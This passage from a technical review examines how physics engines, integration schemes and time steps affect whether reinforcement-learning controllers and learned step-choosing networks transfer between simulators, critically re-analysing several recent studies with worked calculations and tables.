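A more recent study, *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), matches the engines much more closely. The researchers trained controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to imitate 14 recorded human motions of varying difficulty. They trained them in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, and used MuJoCo only for testing. The controllers had no further training in the simulators where they were tested. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body parts exceeded half a metre at any moment.

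PolySim's software gives the engines the same friction, motor gains, gravity, masses and integration step, as far as each engine allows. It also converts units and joint ranges, so that an output between −1 and 1 means the same movement everywhere. The contact solvers and integrators remain different. The success rates of controllers trained in a single simulator were:

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
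|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| Isaac Sim | 0.143 | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.036 |
| Genesis | 0.043 | 0.721 | 1.000 | 0.121 |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both come from NVIDIA and use PhysX, yet controllers moved between them succeeded in only 14% and 32% of attempts. Controllers moved from Isaac Sim to Genesis, which uses an unrelated engine, succeeded in 60%. The engine's name is therefore a poor guide to how much two simulators differ, and unmatched settings or motor models may matter as much as the solver. The integrator's effect can't be isolated from the data in the table.

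To train on a mixture of simulators, PolySim runs many copies of the robot in parallel, some in each simulator, and pools their experience for every update of a single network. The simulators run as separate programs and exchange data directly between graphics processors. An update with all three takes 5.0 seconds, only slightly longer than the 4.7 seconds it takes with Genesis alone, the slowest of the three.

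Controllers trained in all three simulators succeeded in 56.4% of attempts in MuJoCo. That is 52.8 percentage points higher than controllers trained only in Isaac Sim, 44.3 higher than those trained only in Genesis and 6.4 higher than those trained only in Isaac Gym. Lei and colleagues report the 52.8-point gain in their abstract, but the 6.4-point gain is more relevant to someone who can choose which single simulator to train in. Every success rate in the matrix is a multiple of 1/140, which suggests ten attempts at each of the 14 motions. If so, controllers trained in all three simulators succeeded 79 times and those trained only in Isaac Gym succeeded 70 times, a difference smaller than the number of attempts at a single motion. Without repeated training runs from other random seeds, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

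Adding a training simulator did not always help. Controllers trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis had a 10.0% success rate in MuJoCo, slightly below those trained in Genesis alone and far below those trained in Isaac Gym alone. In Isaac Gym, however, the same pair gave a 40.0% success rate, compared with 14.3% for Isaac Sim alone and 4.3% for Genesis alone. Controllers trained in all three simulators succeeded in 92.9% of attempts in Isaac Gym, slightly below the 100% for those trained only in Isaac Gym.

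Lei and colleagues compared training on a mixture of simulators with two alternatives. The first, tested on five motions, was to train in one simulator after another, for the same number of iterations in each. This raised the success rate in unseen simulators by at most about five percentage points, and lowered it in MuJoCo. Training in the later simulators seems to have overwritten what the network learned in the earlier ones. The second alternative was to vary the physical parameters within one simulator. Controllers trained this way succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo attempts, as did controllers trained on a mixture of Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym, while those trained on a mixture of all three simulators succeeded every time. This second comparison covered only one motion.

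Controllers trained on several mixtures of simulators also ran on a real G1, and all of them reportedly worked. Their training had also varied physical parameters, and no controller trained in a single simulator was tested for comparison, so the trials do not show what the mixture contributed.

### The theorem behind the mixture

Lei and colleagues offer a proof that a mixture has a smaller gap to reality than any single simulator. Let $T_0(s,a)$ be the distribution of the next state in reality and $T_i(s,a)$ the distribution in simulator $i$. The distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other, using the cheapest plan. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest such distance between simulator $i$ and reality over all states and actions. The discounted form of the earlier bound on lost return then says that no controller's return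 can differ by more than

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L_V\,\Delta_i,$$

where $L_V$ limits how fast the value changes with the state. The mixture draws each next state from simulator $i$ with probability $w_i$. The proof assumes that some choice of weights brings it closer to reality than the best single simulator:

$$\min_w\,\sup_{s,a}\,W_1\Bigl(T_0,\ \sum_i w_i T_i\Bigr) < \min_i \Delta_i.$$

With this assumption, the upper bound for the best mixture is smaller than the bound for any single simulator. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption, which is harder to satisfy than it looks.

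Mixing the simulators' distributions does not average their states, although Lei and colleagues picture the simulators as points scattered around reality, with the mixture somewhere in the middle. If reality and the simulators are deterministic, the mixture's distance from reality at a given state is the weighted average of the simulators' distances, which cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. In the pendulum step worked out by hand near the start, explicit Euler's angle was 0.0016 radians too small and semi-implicit Euler's was 0.0021 too large. An even mixture of the two is off by 0.00185 on average, which is worse than explicit Euler alone. A simulator that returned the mean of the two angles would be off by only 0.00025, but the theorem does not include such a simulator.

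The assumption can still hold for deterministic simulators if their errors occur in different situations. Suppose one simulator has an error of two units whenever a foot lands and no error in flight, and another has the reverse. Each has a worst error of two, while an even mixture has an error of one everywhere. The paper does not test whether Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis complement each other in this way.

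The theorem's mixture picks a simulator afresh at every step, whereas each simulated robot in PolySim stays in one engine. The theorem also requires the best mixture weights, which can't be found without knowing the real dynamics. In addition, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap between simulated and real returns. To link the two, the proof relies on the assertion that some controller in the class comes arbitrarily close to the bound, but the theorem is stated for any class of controllers. A class with only one controller is a counterexample, because if that controller earns the same return in Isaac Gym as in reality, Isaac Gym's gap is zero, while the mixture's gap may not be.

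Joint training may help simply because a network that has to succeed in three simulators cannot rely on a quirk that only one of them has. This fits some of the results, but it does not explain why training in Isaac Gym alone worked nearly as well in MuJoCo as training in all three.

### A longer step inside one engine

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, kept MuJoCo and changed the time step, but they retrained the controller. They studied the reward for a walking humanoid. PhySA adds to the usual reward a score for how the gait looks, given by a model that rates video clips, and penalties for rough motion, measured by joint acceleration. The program adjusts these penalties between phases of training.

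Gymnasium's humanoid normally covers 0.015 seconds per action in five steps of 0.003. Fu and colleagues set the step to 1/60 of a second (about 0.0167) and trained three new controllers, whose joint acceleration was nearly five times as high. They conclude that the integration scheme is a major reason smooth gaits fail to carry over to other simulators.

The controller reportedly acted equally often in both conditions, but this can be only roughly true because the original control period of 0.015 seconds is not a multiple of the longer time step. With one step per action, the control period grows slightly, to 0.0167 seconds. With five steps per action, as before, the controller would have acted 12 times per second instead of 67, which alone could have ruined the gait.

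One proposed explanation is that five short steps average out spikes in the contact force, while a single long step does not. This explanation is incomplete if acceleration was computed from joint positions recorded once per action. In that case, the same change in joint speed gives 10% less acceleration over 0.0167 seconds than over 0.015 seconds, so the joints must have moved more roughly, either because the coarsely simulated contacts jolted them or because training produced a different gait. Running the original controllers at the longer step, without retraining, would show how much of the roughness comes from the contacts.

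The evidence from other engines is weaker still. In one long training run in MuJoCo, PhySA cut joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an existing method, but over three new runs the reduction was 7.2% and not statistically significant. In Isaac Lab, direct transfer gave a reduction of 2.2%, also not significant. Making the smoothness term 50 to 60 times larger, which can affect a controller only through retraining, gave a reduction of about 1%. Because the gain in MuJoCo is so uncertain, the small reductions in Isaac Lab are little evidence that the change of engine weakened the effect. Fu and colleagues name an experiment that would test the integrator directly, a full training run in Isaac at MuJoCo's time step, but they have not done it.

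### A light leg and a held torque

A failure in the simulation of a very small robot is better evidence that the time step can matter, because the engineers first ruled out some other common causes. *Around the World* (Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong, 2026) describes a walking controller for a quadruped that weighs 270 grams and has lower leg links of about one gram each. The engineers replayed a recorded run of a frozen controller in MuJoCo, Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab, with the same fitted motor parameters in all three. They also fed identical recorded states into each simulator's code for building the network's inputs. The resulting inputs agreed to the limit of single precision, so differences in their order, scale or angle conventions could not explain the failure.

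Isaac Gym failed badly with a 2-millisecond physics step in effort mode, where outside code calculates each motor's torque and the engine holds it constant during the step. MuJoCo ran in the same mode without trouble with a 1-millisecond step. Flores Alvarez and colleagues attribute the failure to how the held torque interacts with Isaac Gym's contact solver, which runs several iterations while the torque stays fixed.

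A quick calculation supports their focus on the contacts. A damping torque held constant over each time step makes a free joint unstable when the damping coefficient times the step exceeds twice the joint's inertia. Their fitted damping is 0.0274 and the motor rotor's inertia is 0.000657, both in SI units. With a 2-millisecond step, damping removes about 8% of the joint's speed per step, while instability requires more than 200%. So if the model included the rotor's inertia as intended, damping alone would not have made the joint unstable, even with an almost massless leg.

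The comparison still changes the time step and the engine together. An Isaac Gym run at 1 millisecond in effort mode, or a MuJoCo run at 2 milliseconds, would have separated their effects, but the paper reports neither. The team solved the problem in practice by training a new controller with position drives, where the engine computes the torque from a target angle. This second controller ran without further training in Isaac Lab, in MuJoCo (with effort mode at 1 millisecond) and on the robot, which walked upright and upside down.

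### Networks that choose the step

In two astronomy studies by the same pair of researchers, neural networks choose the time steps for a simulation of bodies moving under gravity, rather than controlling a machine inside a simulator. The simulation needs short steps when two bodies pass close to each other, but at other times short steps waste computation. Since the true paths are chaotic, both studies measure accuracy by how well the simulation conserves total energy.

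*Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Time-Stepping in the Chaotic Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (Saz Ulibarrena and Portegies Zwart, 2025) trained a network to pick one of ten accuracy settings for simulating three bodies of equal mass. Training used Hermite, a fourth-order integrator that already shortens its own steps when bodies approach, so the network only scales the steps Hermite calculates. The paper then tested the network with two other integrators, without further training. With Huayno, which also adapts its steps, the network still detected close encounters, but the final energy error was about 100 times larger. With Symple, which takes steps of the fixed size it is given, the error reached the permitted maximum early in the run.

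Both results come from a single starting arrangement, and some of the extra error with Huayno may come from the integrator, which is a second-order method. The failure with Symple is easier to explain because the network's ten choices set the time step directly, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$, and no built-in rule shortens it during an encounter. A network retrained for Symple finished the same run with a low energy error. Its errors were also mostly low across 100 starting arrangements, but it took too much computing time to be competitive.

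*ReLaTS* (Saz Ulibarrena and Portegies Zwart, 2026) reports much better transfer for a different kind of step. It simulates a star cluster in which one star has planets, using one integrator for the stars and another for the planets. The network chooses how often the two integrators exchange gravitational forces, at intervals between 50 and 10,000 years. It trained with ph4 for the cluster and Huayno for the planets, and was then tested without retraining on Hermite for the cluster and ph4 for the planets. Over ten starting conditions each for clusters of 5, 9 and 15 stars, it still balanced accuracy against computing time at least about as well as fixed intervals did.

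They conclude that the network works independently of the integrators. The swap was fairly mild, because ph4 is also a fourth-order Hermite method, so only the planets got a really different scheme. The network is also well shielded from such changes. Its only inputs are the gravitational potential at the planets' star and the current energy error, and most of the error it manages comes from the exchange of forces, not from the integrators on either side. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the network's choice went directly into the integrator that the researchers replaced.

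The fixed network from *ReLaTS* also worked in a single run on a cluster of 1,000 stars with a third kind of integrator, which approximates the pull of distant groups of stars. For a system of three stars and a disc of dust and gas, which changes over years instead of millennia, the researchers altered the range of steps and retrained the network for 50 episodes.

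## Training controllers for more than one time step

When a controller fails at a new time step, an engineer can retrain it at that step, or vary the step during training so that one controller works across a range of steps. Both remedies need a training algorithm that works at every step used, but several popular algorithms fail when the step is short.

### Why Q-learning breaks down at short steps

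Cyranka and colleagues trained their deep networks with TD3, which, like DDPG, is a descendant of Q-learning. Algorithms in this family learn a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ for one step and following the controller from then on. Training shifts the controller towards actions with a higher $Q$. The function $V(s)$ is the return from following the controller throughout. Tallec and colleagues proved that $Q$ and $V$ differ only by a term of order $h$, so at short time steps $Q$ carries almost no information about which action is better.

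The argument is short. With each reward multiplied by $h$ and a discount of $\gamma^h$ per step,

$$Q(s,a) = h\,r(s,a) + \gamma^h\,V(s').$$

The simulator holds the action for a time $h$, so $s' = s + h f(s,a) + O(h^2)$. If $V$ is smooth, then $V(s') = V(s) + h\,\nabla V(s)\cdot f(s,a) + O(h^2)$, and $\gamma^h = 1 + h\ln\gamma + O(h^2)$. Multiplying out gives

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + h\,\bigl[\,r(s,a) + \nabla V(s)\cdot f(s,a) + \ln\gamma\;V(s)\,\bigr] + O(h^2).$$

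Only the bracket depends on the action, and it is multiplied by $h$, so the difference between a good action and a bad one shrinks with the time step. An action that lasts a millisecond changes very little before the controller chooses another.

Switching the pendulum's motor from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other changes the acceleration by 12 radians per second squared. Suppose that, in some state, an extra radian per second of angular velocity increases the time-normalised return by 2 points.

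| Step (s) | Difference in velocity after one step (rad/s) | Difference in $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

On this scale, the two-second swing-up from the earlier example scores −12. A network that estimates $Q$ to within 0.3, an error of 2.5%, still ranks the two torques correctly at a time step of 0.05 seconds, but at 0.005 seconds the error is much larger than the difference between their values. Leaving the factor $h$ out of the rewards doesn't help, because that enlarges $V$ and the differences by the same factor.

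The smoothness assumption fails in places. Tallec and colleagues point out that the pendulum's best possible return jumps at the boundary between states from which the rod can go straight up and states from which it needs another swing. A single short action can still matter a great deal at that boundary, although the collapse applies elsewhere.

### Rescaling the advantage

The remedy is to learn the bracket directly. Define the rescaled advantage

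$$A_h(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{h},$$

which tends to the bracket as $h$ goes to zero and still ranks the actions. The idea goes back to Leemon Baird's advantage updating of 1994, which Baird had tested only on a linear problem with a quadratic cost. Tallec and colleagues turned it into an algorithm for deep networks, Deep Advantage Updating. It trains one network for $V$ and another, $\bar A$, for the advantage, and combines them as

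$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + h\,\bigl[\bar A(s,a) - \bar A(s,\pi(s))\bigr],$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the controller's own action. The subtraction forces the advantage of that action to be zero. Without it, training could move any function of the state out of $V$ and into the advantage, divided by $h$, without changing $Q$, and the advantage network could drift to huge values at short steps.

Exploration also needs attention when the step shrinks, because random noise drawn independently at every step averages out. On the pendulum, independent random torques with a standard deviation of 1 change the velocity over one second by about $3\sqrt{h}$, which is 0.67 radians per second at $h = 0.05$ and 0.21 at $h = 0.005$. Tallec and colleagues prove that, in the limit as the step approaches zero, a controller that replaces some of its actions with random ones follows a deterministic path. They instead use noise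 that stays correlated over a fixed stretch of simulated time.

The other is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. It has to shrink in proportion to $h$ when updates are made along a trajectory. If it shrinks faster, the weights stop changing in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, they can diverge within an arbitrarily short simulated time.

Tallec and colleagues compared their algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, with DDPG on five Gym tasks, averaging five training runs per setting. They scaled DDPG's discount factor correctly, so short-sightedness cannot explain its failures. DDPG got worse on Ant and Half Cheetah as the time step shrank, and its results on the pendulum became more erratic as training went on. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at all the time steps they tried on the pendulum, the ant and a two-legged walker. The cart-pole results were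 too noisy to interpret. Deep Advantage Updating was not clearly insensitive to the time step on Half Cheetah, possibly because the robot can get stuck in several poor gaits, such as walking on its head, which would make $V$ discontinuous.

Tallec and colleagues trained a new network at each time step and scored it at that same step. The algorithm spares an engineer from retuning the training when the control period changes, but the experiments did not test whether a network trained at 0.05 seconds would work at 0.01 seconds. Tallec and colleagues also left out algorithms such as PPO, which do not rank actions by a learned $Q$, and suggest that some of these may already be insensitive to the time step if set up properly.

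Zhu's cart-pole experiment, described earlier, did test frozen controllers. Those trained with the continuous-time version of Q-learning transferred to shorter control periods far better than those trained with ordinary Q-learning.

### Varying the step during training

A simple way to train one controller for several time steps is to sample a new time step at the start of each training episode. The controller achieves a high average return only if it performs well across the whole range. The designer must decide whether to also give the controller the current time step as an input.

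The linear balancing controller from the earlier calculations shows the difference. It applies an angular acceleration of $-55\theta - d\,\theta'$, and holding each action for longer reduces its damping. With the original velocity gain, $d = 1.5$, the rod becomes unstable at a control period of 0.1 seconds. Training over a range of control periods that includes 0.1 seconds would therefore favour a higher gain. Each entry below is again the factor by which a small oscillation grows or shrinks in one second.

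| Simulator | $d = 1.5$ | $d = 4.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact motion, control period 0.1 s | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| Exact motion, control period 0.05 s | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Exact motion, control period 0.025 s | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| One E step of 0.05 s per action | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| One SI step of 0.05 s per action | 0.46 | 0.10 |

One fixed gain of 4.1 works in every row. A controller that receives the control period as an input could instead adjust its gain, using 4.1 at 0.1 seconds, 2.8 at 0.05 and 2.2 at 0.025 to get the same factor of 0.47 each time. A gain of 2.2 needs only about half as much torque as 4.1 to brake a rod moving at a given speed, which matters if the motor's torque is limited. But if the control loop slows down and the controller still receives the old period, its gain will be too low.

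The higher gain also makes the controller work under explicit Euler, even though it was selected using only exact motion. Near upright, explicit Euler and a longer control period harm the controller in similar ways because both make the feedback respond to an outdated position, so protecting against one also protects against the other. This may not hold for a whole swing-up, where explicit Euler adds energy even with the motor off.

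### A world model that receives the step

*Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (Nhu, Son and Lin, 2025) reports the most thorough test of a step-varying method. A world model is a network that predicts how a state will change under a given action. A planner can use it to test sequences of actions before the robot carries them out. Nhu and colleagues started from an existing system, TD-MPC2, which uses an encoder to compress each observation into a short vector $z$ and predicts the next vector, the reward and the value. They made the time step $\Delta t$ an input to every part of the system except the encoder.

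They also changed the form of the prediction. TD-MPC2 outputs the next vector directly, while the time-aware version outputs a change:

$$z_{\text{next}} = z + \tau\,d(z, a, \Delta t), \qquad \tau = \max(0,\ 5 + \log_{10}\Delta t).$$

Training failed to converge on some tasks when $\tau$ was replaced by $\Delta t$, the more obvious choice. The logarithm narrows the range, so $\tau$ rises only from 2.0 at 1 millisecond to 3.7 at 50 milliseconds. For slow, steady motion, the true change grows 50-fold between those two steps, so the network $d$ has to supply the remaining factor of 27.

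Nhu and colleagues call this formula Euler integration and also tried a version modelled on RK4. Both operate on the compressed vector inside the world model. The simulator moves the robot with its own integrator, so switching between the two formulas does not test robustness to changes in that integrator.

For each episode, the training program drew $\Delta t$ between 1 and 50 milliseconds from a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of the step the same probability. The default step was 2.5 milliseconds. Nine tasks came from Meta-World, a suite of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a tap or putting a ball through a hoop. Three others required steering the solution of an equation to zero. These used Burgers' equation (a simplified model of fluid flow), the Allen–Cahn equation (which describes the separation of phases in an alloy) and the wave equation. For these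 three tasks, the step ranged from 0.01 to 1 second. Each result combines three training runs with ten test episodes each.

Nhu and colleagues report that the time-aware model did better than the fixed-step baseline across the tasks, most clearly at steps longer than the default. Both versions of the model succeeded every time on the basketball task at the default step of 2.5 milliseconds, so training on a mixture of time steps had not reduced their performance there. On the tap-opening task, success was still about 90% at 50 milliseconds, or about 27 of 30 episodes. Even if the episodes were independent, the true rate could be between roughly 73% and 98%, and the uncertainty is larger still because each figure comes from only three networks.

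*Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* also trained baselines at other fixed steps on three tasks. Those trained at steps of 10 milliseconds or more never succeeded, whatever step they were tested at. Here long steps caused the failure, the opposite of what Tallec and colleagues studied. The time-aware model could do the tasks at a 10-millisecond step, so a step of that length does not make them impossible. The paper's project page suggests that the long-step models miss transitions they need to learn the dynamics.

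That explanation is plausible, but the baselines also have a different architecture, which predicts the next vector directly. Training the time-aware architecture at a fixed time step of 10 milliseconds would separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of varying the time step during training.

Nhu and colleagues stress that their method needs no extra training data, which is true if data is counted in steps but not if it is counted in simulated time. The log-uniform mixture averages 12.5 milliseconds per step, so the same 1.5 million steps cover five times as much simulated time as they do at the default of 2.5 milliseconds. The extra simulated time alone can't explain the method's success, because a baseline at a fixed 10 milliseconds had four times as much as the default and failed.

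The choice of distribution matters too. Nhu and colleagues also tried drawing the step uniformly between 1 and 50 milliseconds, which changes how often training visits each part of the range:

| Step (ms) | Share of episodes, log-uniform | Share of episodes, uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.5 | 23% | 3% |
| 2.5 to 10 | 35% | 15% |
| 10 to 30 | 28% | 41% |
| 30 to 50 | 13% | 41% |

Uniform sampling generally gave better results at steps of 30 milliseconds or more and, on some tasks, worse results at short steps, which is unsurprising given the shares. Anyone who expects the native step to remain the most common one in use should sample it often during training.

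They offer a theoretical reason why one model can work for many step lengths. If the average rate of change over a long step is almost the same as over any shorter one, a model that predicts the long step well can predict the shorter ones by a simple rescaling. The argument assumes that the network learns this rescaling. It also fits free movement better than contact, because when a gripper hits an object partway through a step, the average rate depends on when the impact occurs.

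### Which step did the training vary?

Nhu and colleagues describe $\Delta t$ as setting the rate of observation and control. For Burgers' equation, it is clear that only the control period varied, because the simulator needs a step of 1 millisecond to remain stable and the shortest control period in training was 10 milliseconds.

For the robot arm, they do not specify whether the physics engine's own step also changed, but one detail suggests that it did. In a comparison with another world model, they say a Meta-World trajectory is 99 steps long. At 2.5 milliseconds each, those steps would last about a quarter of a second, hardly enough for an arm to pick up a ball and carry it to a hoop. It seems more likely that 2.5 milliseconds is the engine's integration step and that each action covers several of these steps. Setting $\Delta t$ to 50 milliseconds would then have made both the integration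 step and the control period 20 times as long.

The baseline and the time-aware model may have been tested under different simulated physics. Nhu and colleagues ran the baseline at longer steps by repeating each action, twice for a 5-millisecond step and twenty times for a 50-millisecond step. If the engine kept its native step during those repeats, the baseline was tested only with a longer control period, while the time-aware model may also have been tested with a coarser simulation.

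Either way, these tests cover only frozen models at time steps within the range used in training. They support the claim that the method protects against a change of control period within that range. On the robot arm, it may also protect against a change of integration step under the same scheme.

### A controller with its own integrator

The network in *ODE Policy* offers another route to several rates, and it trains at only one. It treats the action, here a target for the robot arm to reach, as a quantity that changes smoothly in time:

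$$\frac{da}{dt} = f_\theta(a, s, z),$$

where $s$ is the arm's measured state and $z$ summarises the camera images and the written instruction. The program starts from the previous action, integrates this equation for eight control steps with $s$ and $z$ held fixed, and then processes new images. Training adjusts $f_\theta$ until the integrated path matches human demonstrations. In some training segments the program shifts the starting action slightly and requires the path to return to the demonstration, so the controller also learns to correct its own drift.

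The equation defines the action at every moment, so a user can compute actions more often than in training. The success rates given earlier for 20, 40 and 80 actions per second correspond to about 379, 373 and 370 successes in 400 trials, ten for each of 40 tasks. The nine-trial difference between the highest and lowest results could easily be chance, and all three results come from a single trained network.

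At every action rate tested, the controller uses new images only every 0.4 seconds. It produces 16 actions in that time at 40 actions per second, and 32 at 80. The extra actions give the arm more points along nearly the same path, but they do not give the controller faster feedback. *ODE Policy* therefore protects against a change in how often a motor controller requires commands. The test does not show what would happen if the camera rate changed.

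It also leaves the simulator's integrator unchanged and varies only the controller's own integration step. The controller's own scheme hardly matters here, since networks trained with RK4, a second-order scheme and Euler finished within one percentage point of each other. However, the networks were retrained for each scheme, and the comparison covers a smooth path over a few tenths of a second.

The team also used the design in reinforcement learning, where each action equals the previous action plus the network's output. A simulated humanoid trained this way with a learned world model imitated recorded motions slightly better than one with an ordinary network, scoring 0.885 against 0.845 on a normalised scale. The team did not include the humanoid in its tests at several rates. In early trials with algorithms that use no world model, the design helped little and sometimes did harm, probably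 because it smoothed out the exploration.

### Controllers that choose how long to act

Some controllers set how long each action lasts. *Deployable Reinforcement Learning with Variable Control Rate* (Wang and Beltrame, 2024) introduced Soft Elastic Actor-Critic, an extension of the standard algorithm SAC in which the network outputs a duration along with the action. In an older approach, the network outputs the number of times to repeat an action of fixed length.

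The duration can be anything from 0.01 to 1 second. To discourage needless decisions and needless delay, the reward for each step is

$$R = r - \varepsilon - \tau,$$

with $r$ the reward for the task, $\varepsilon = 1$ a fixed charge for computing an action, and $\tau$ the duration in seconds. The network also receives the duration and force of its previous action. One benefit follows from the analysis of Tallec and colleagues. The difference in $Q$ between two actions grows with the time they last, so a controller that can choose long actions has an easier ranking problem than one that must act every hundredth of a second.

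Wang and Beltrame tested the idea on a vehicle that has to reach a goal on a flat map, two metres square, without hitting an obstacle. The trained controller typically began with one or two long pushes and then made shorter corrections near the goal. Over 100 trials it used about 25% fewer steps than ordinary SAC and finished sooner. But SAC and PPO both ran at a fixed five actions per second, and neither was trying to save steps. Wang and Beltrame also selected the best of six trained controllers for each algorithm. The experiment shows that a network can learn sensible durations, but a fixed rate chosen with equal care might have done as well. (The published constants can't all be right. A friction coefficient of 0.6 on a 20-kilogram vehicle gives a resistance of 118 newtons, more than the 100 that the controller can apply along either axis.)

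They did not run the controller in a changed simulator, so its robustness to such changes is unknown. Its training covers a wide range of control periods, which might help if a busy computer delivered some actions late. However, the controller always chose those periods itself, so the training may not prepare it for an unexpected delay in the middle of a delicate correction.

The test map moves the vehicle at the average of its old and new velocities, which is exact while the acceleration stays constant, so a long action carries no numerical error. In most simulators, taking one integration step per action would introduce an error that depends on the step's length, so a controller that chose the duration would also choose the size of the error. For a hanging pendulum under explicit Euler, a step of 0.01 seconds multiplies the energy of a small swing by 1.16 every second, and a step of 0.1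 seconds multiplies it by 4.05. A controller free to pick the step could make the rod swing higher without using its motor, much as the evolved soft robots exploited the long steps in their simulator. To prevent this, the designer should fix a short integration step and let the controller choose only how many steps each action covers.

### Varying the scheme itself

None of these methods is designed to vary the simulator's integration scheme. PolySim varies it indirectly by training on several engines, which also differ in how they handle contacts and in many other ways.

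Varying the step does not always make up for this. It helps more when a controller moves from explicit Euler to SI than the reverse. Under explicit Euler, the pendulum's false friction shrinks with the step, so training at steps from 0.05 seconds down to nearly zero would expose the controller both to strong false friction and to almost none, which is close to what happens under SI. SI produces no false friction at any stable step, so a controller trained on SI, even at a hundred different steps, would never be exposed to a rod that gains energy while the motor is off. This applies to controllers trained on the standard pendulum, which uses SI.

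For a mechanical system, varying the scheme takes one extra number. Both Euler schemes update the velocity in the same way, and their position updates are special cases of

$$q_{k+1} = q_k + h\,v_k + c\,h^2\alpha_k,$$

with $c = 0$ for E and $c = 1$ for SI. For small swings of the hanging pendulum with the motor off, the energy grows on average by a factor of $1 + 15(1-c)h^2$ per step. At $h = 0.05$ that is 2.09 per second for $c = 0$, 1.45 for $c = 0.5$ and no growth for $c = 1$. A training program could draw $c$ at random for each episode while keeping $h$ and the control period fixed, so that only the numerical error varied. RK4, which is not a member of this family, would then be a suitable scheme for the test.
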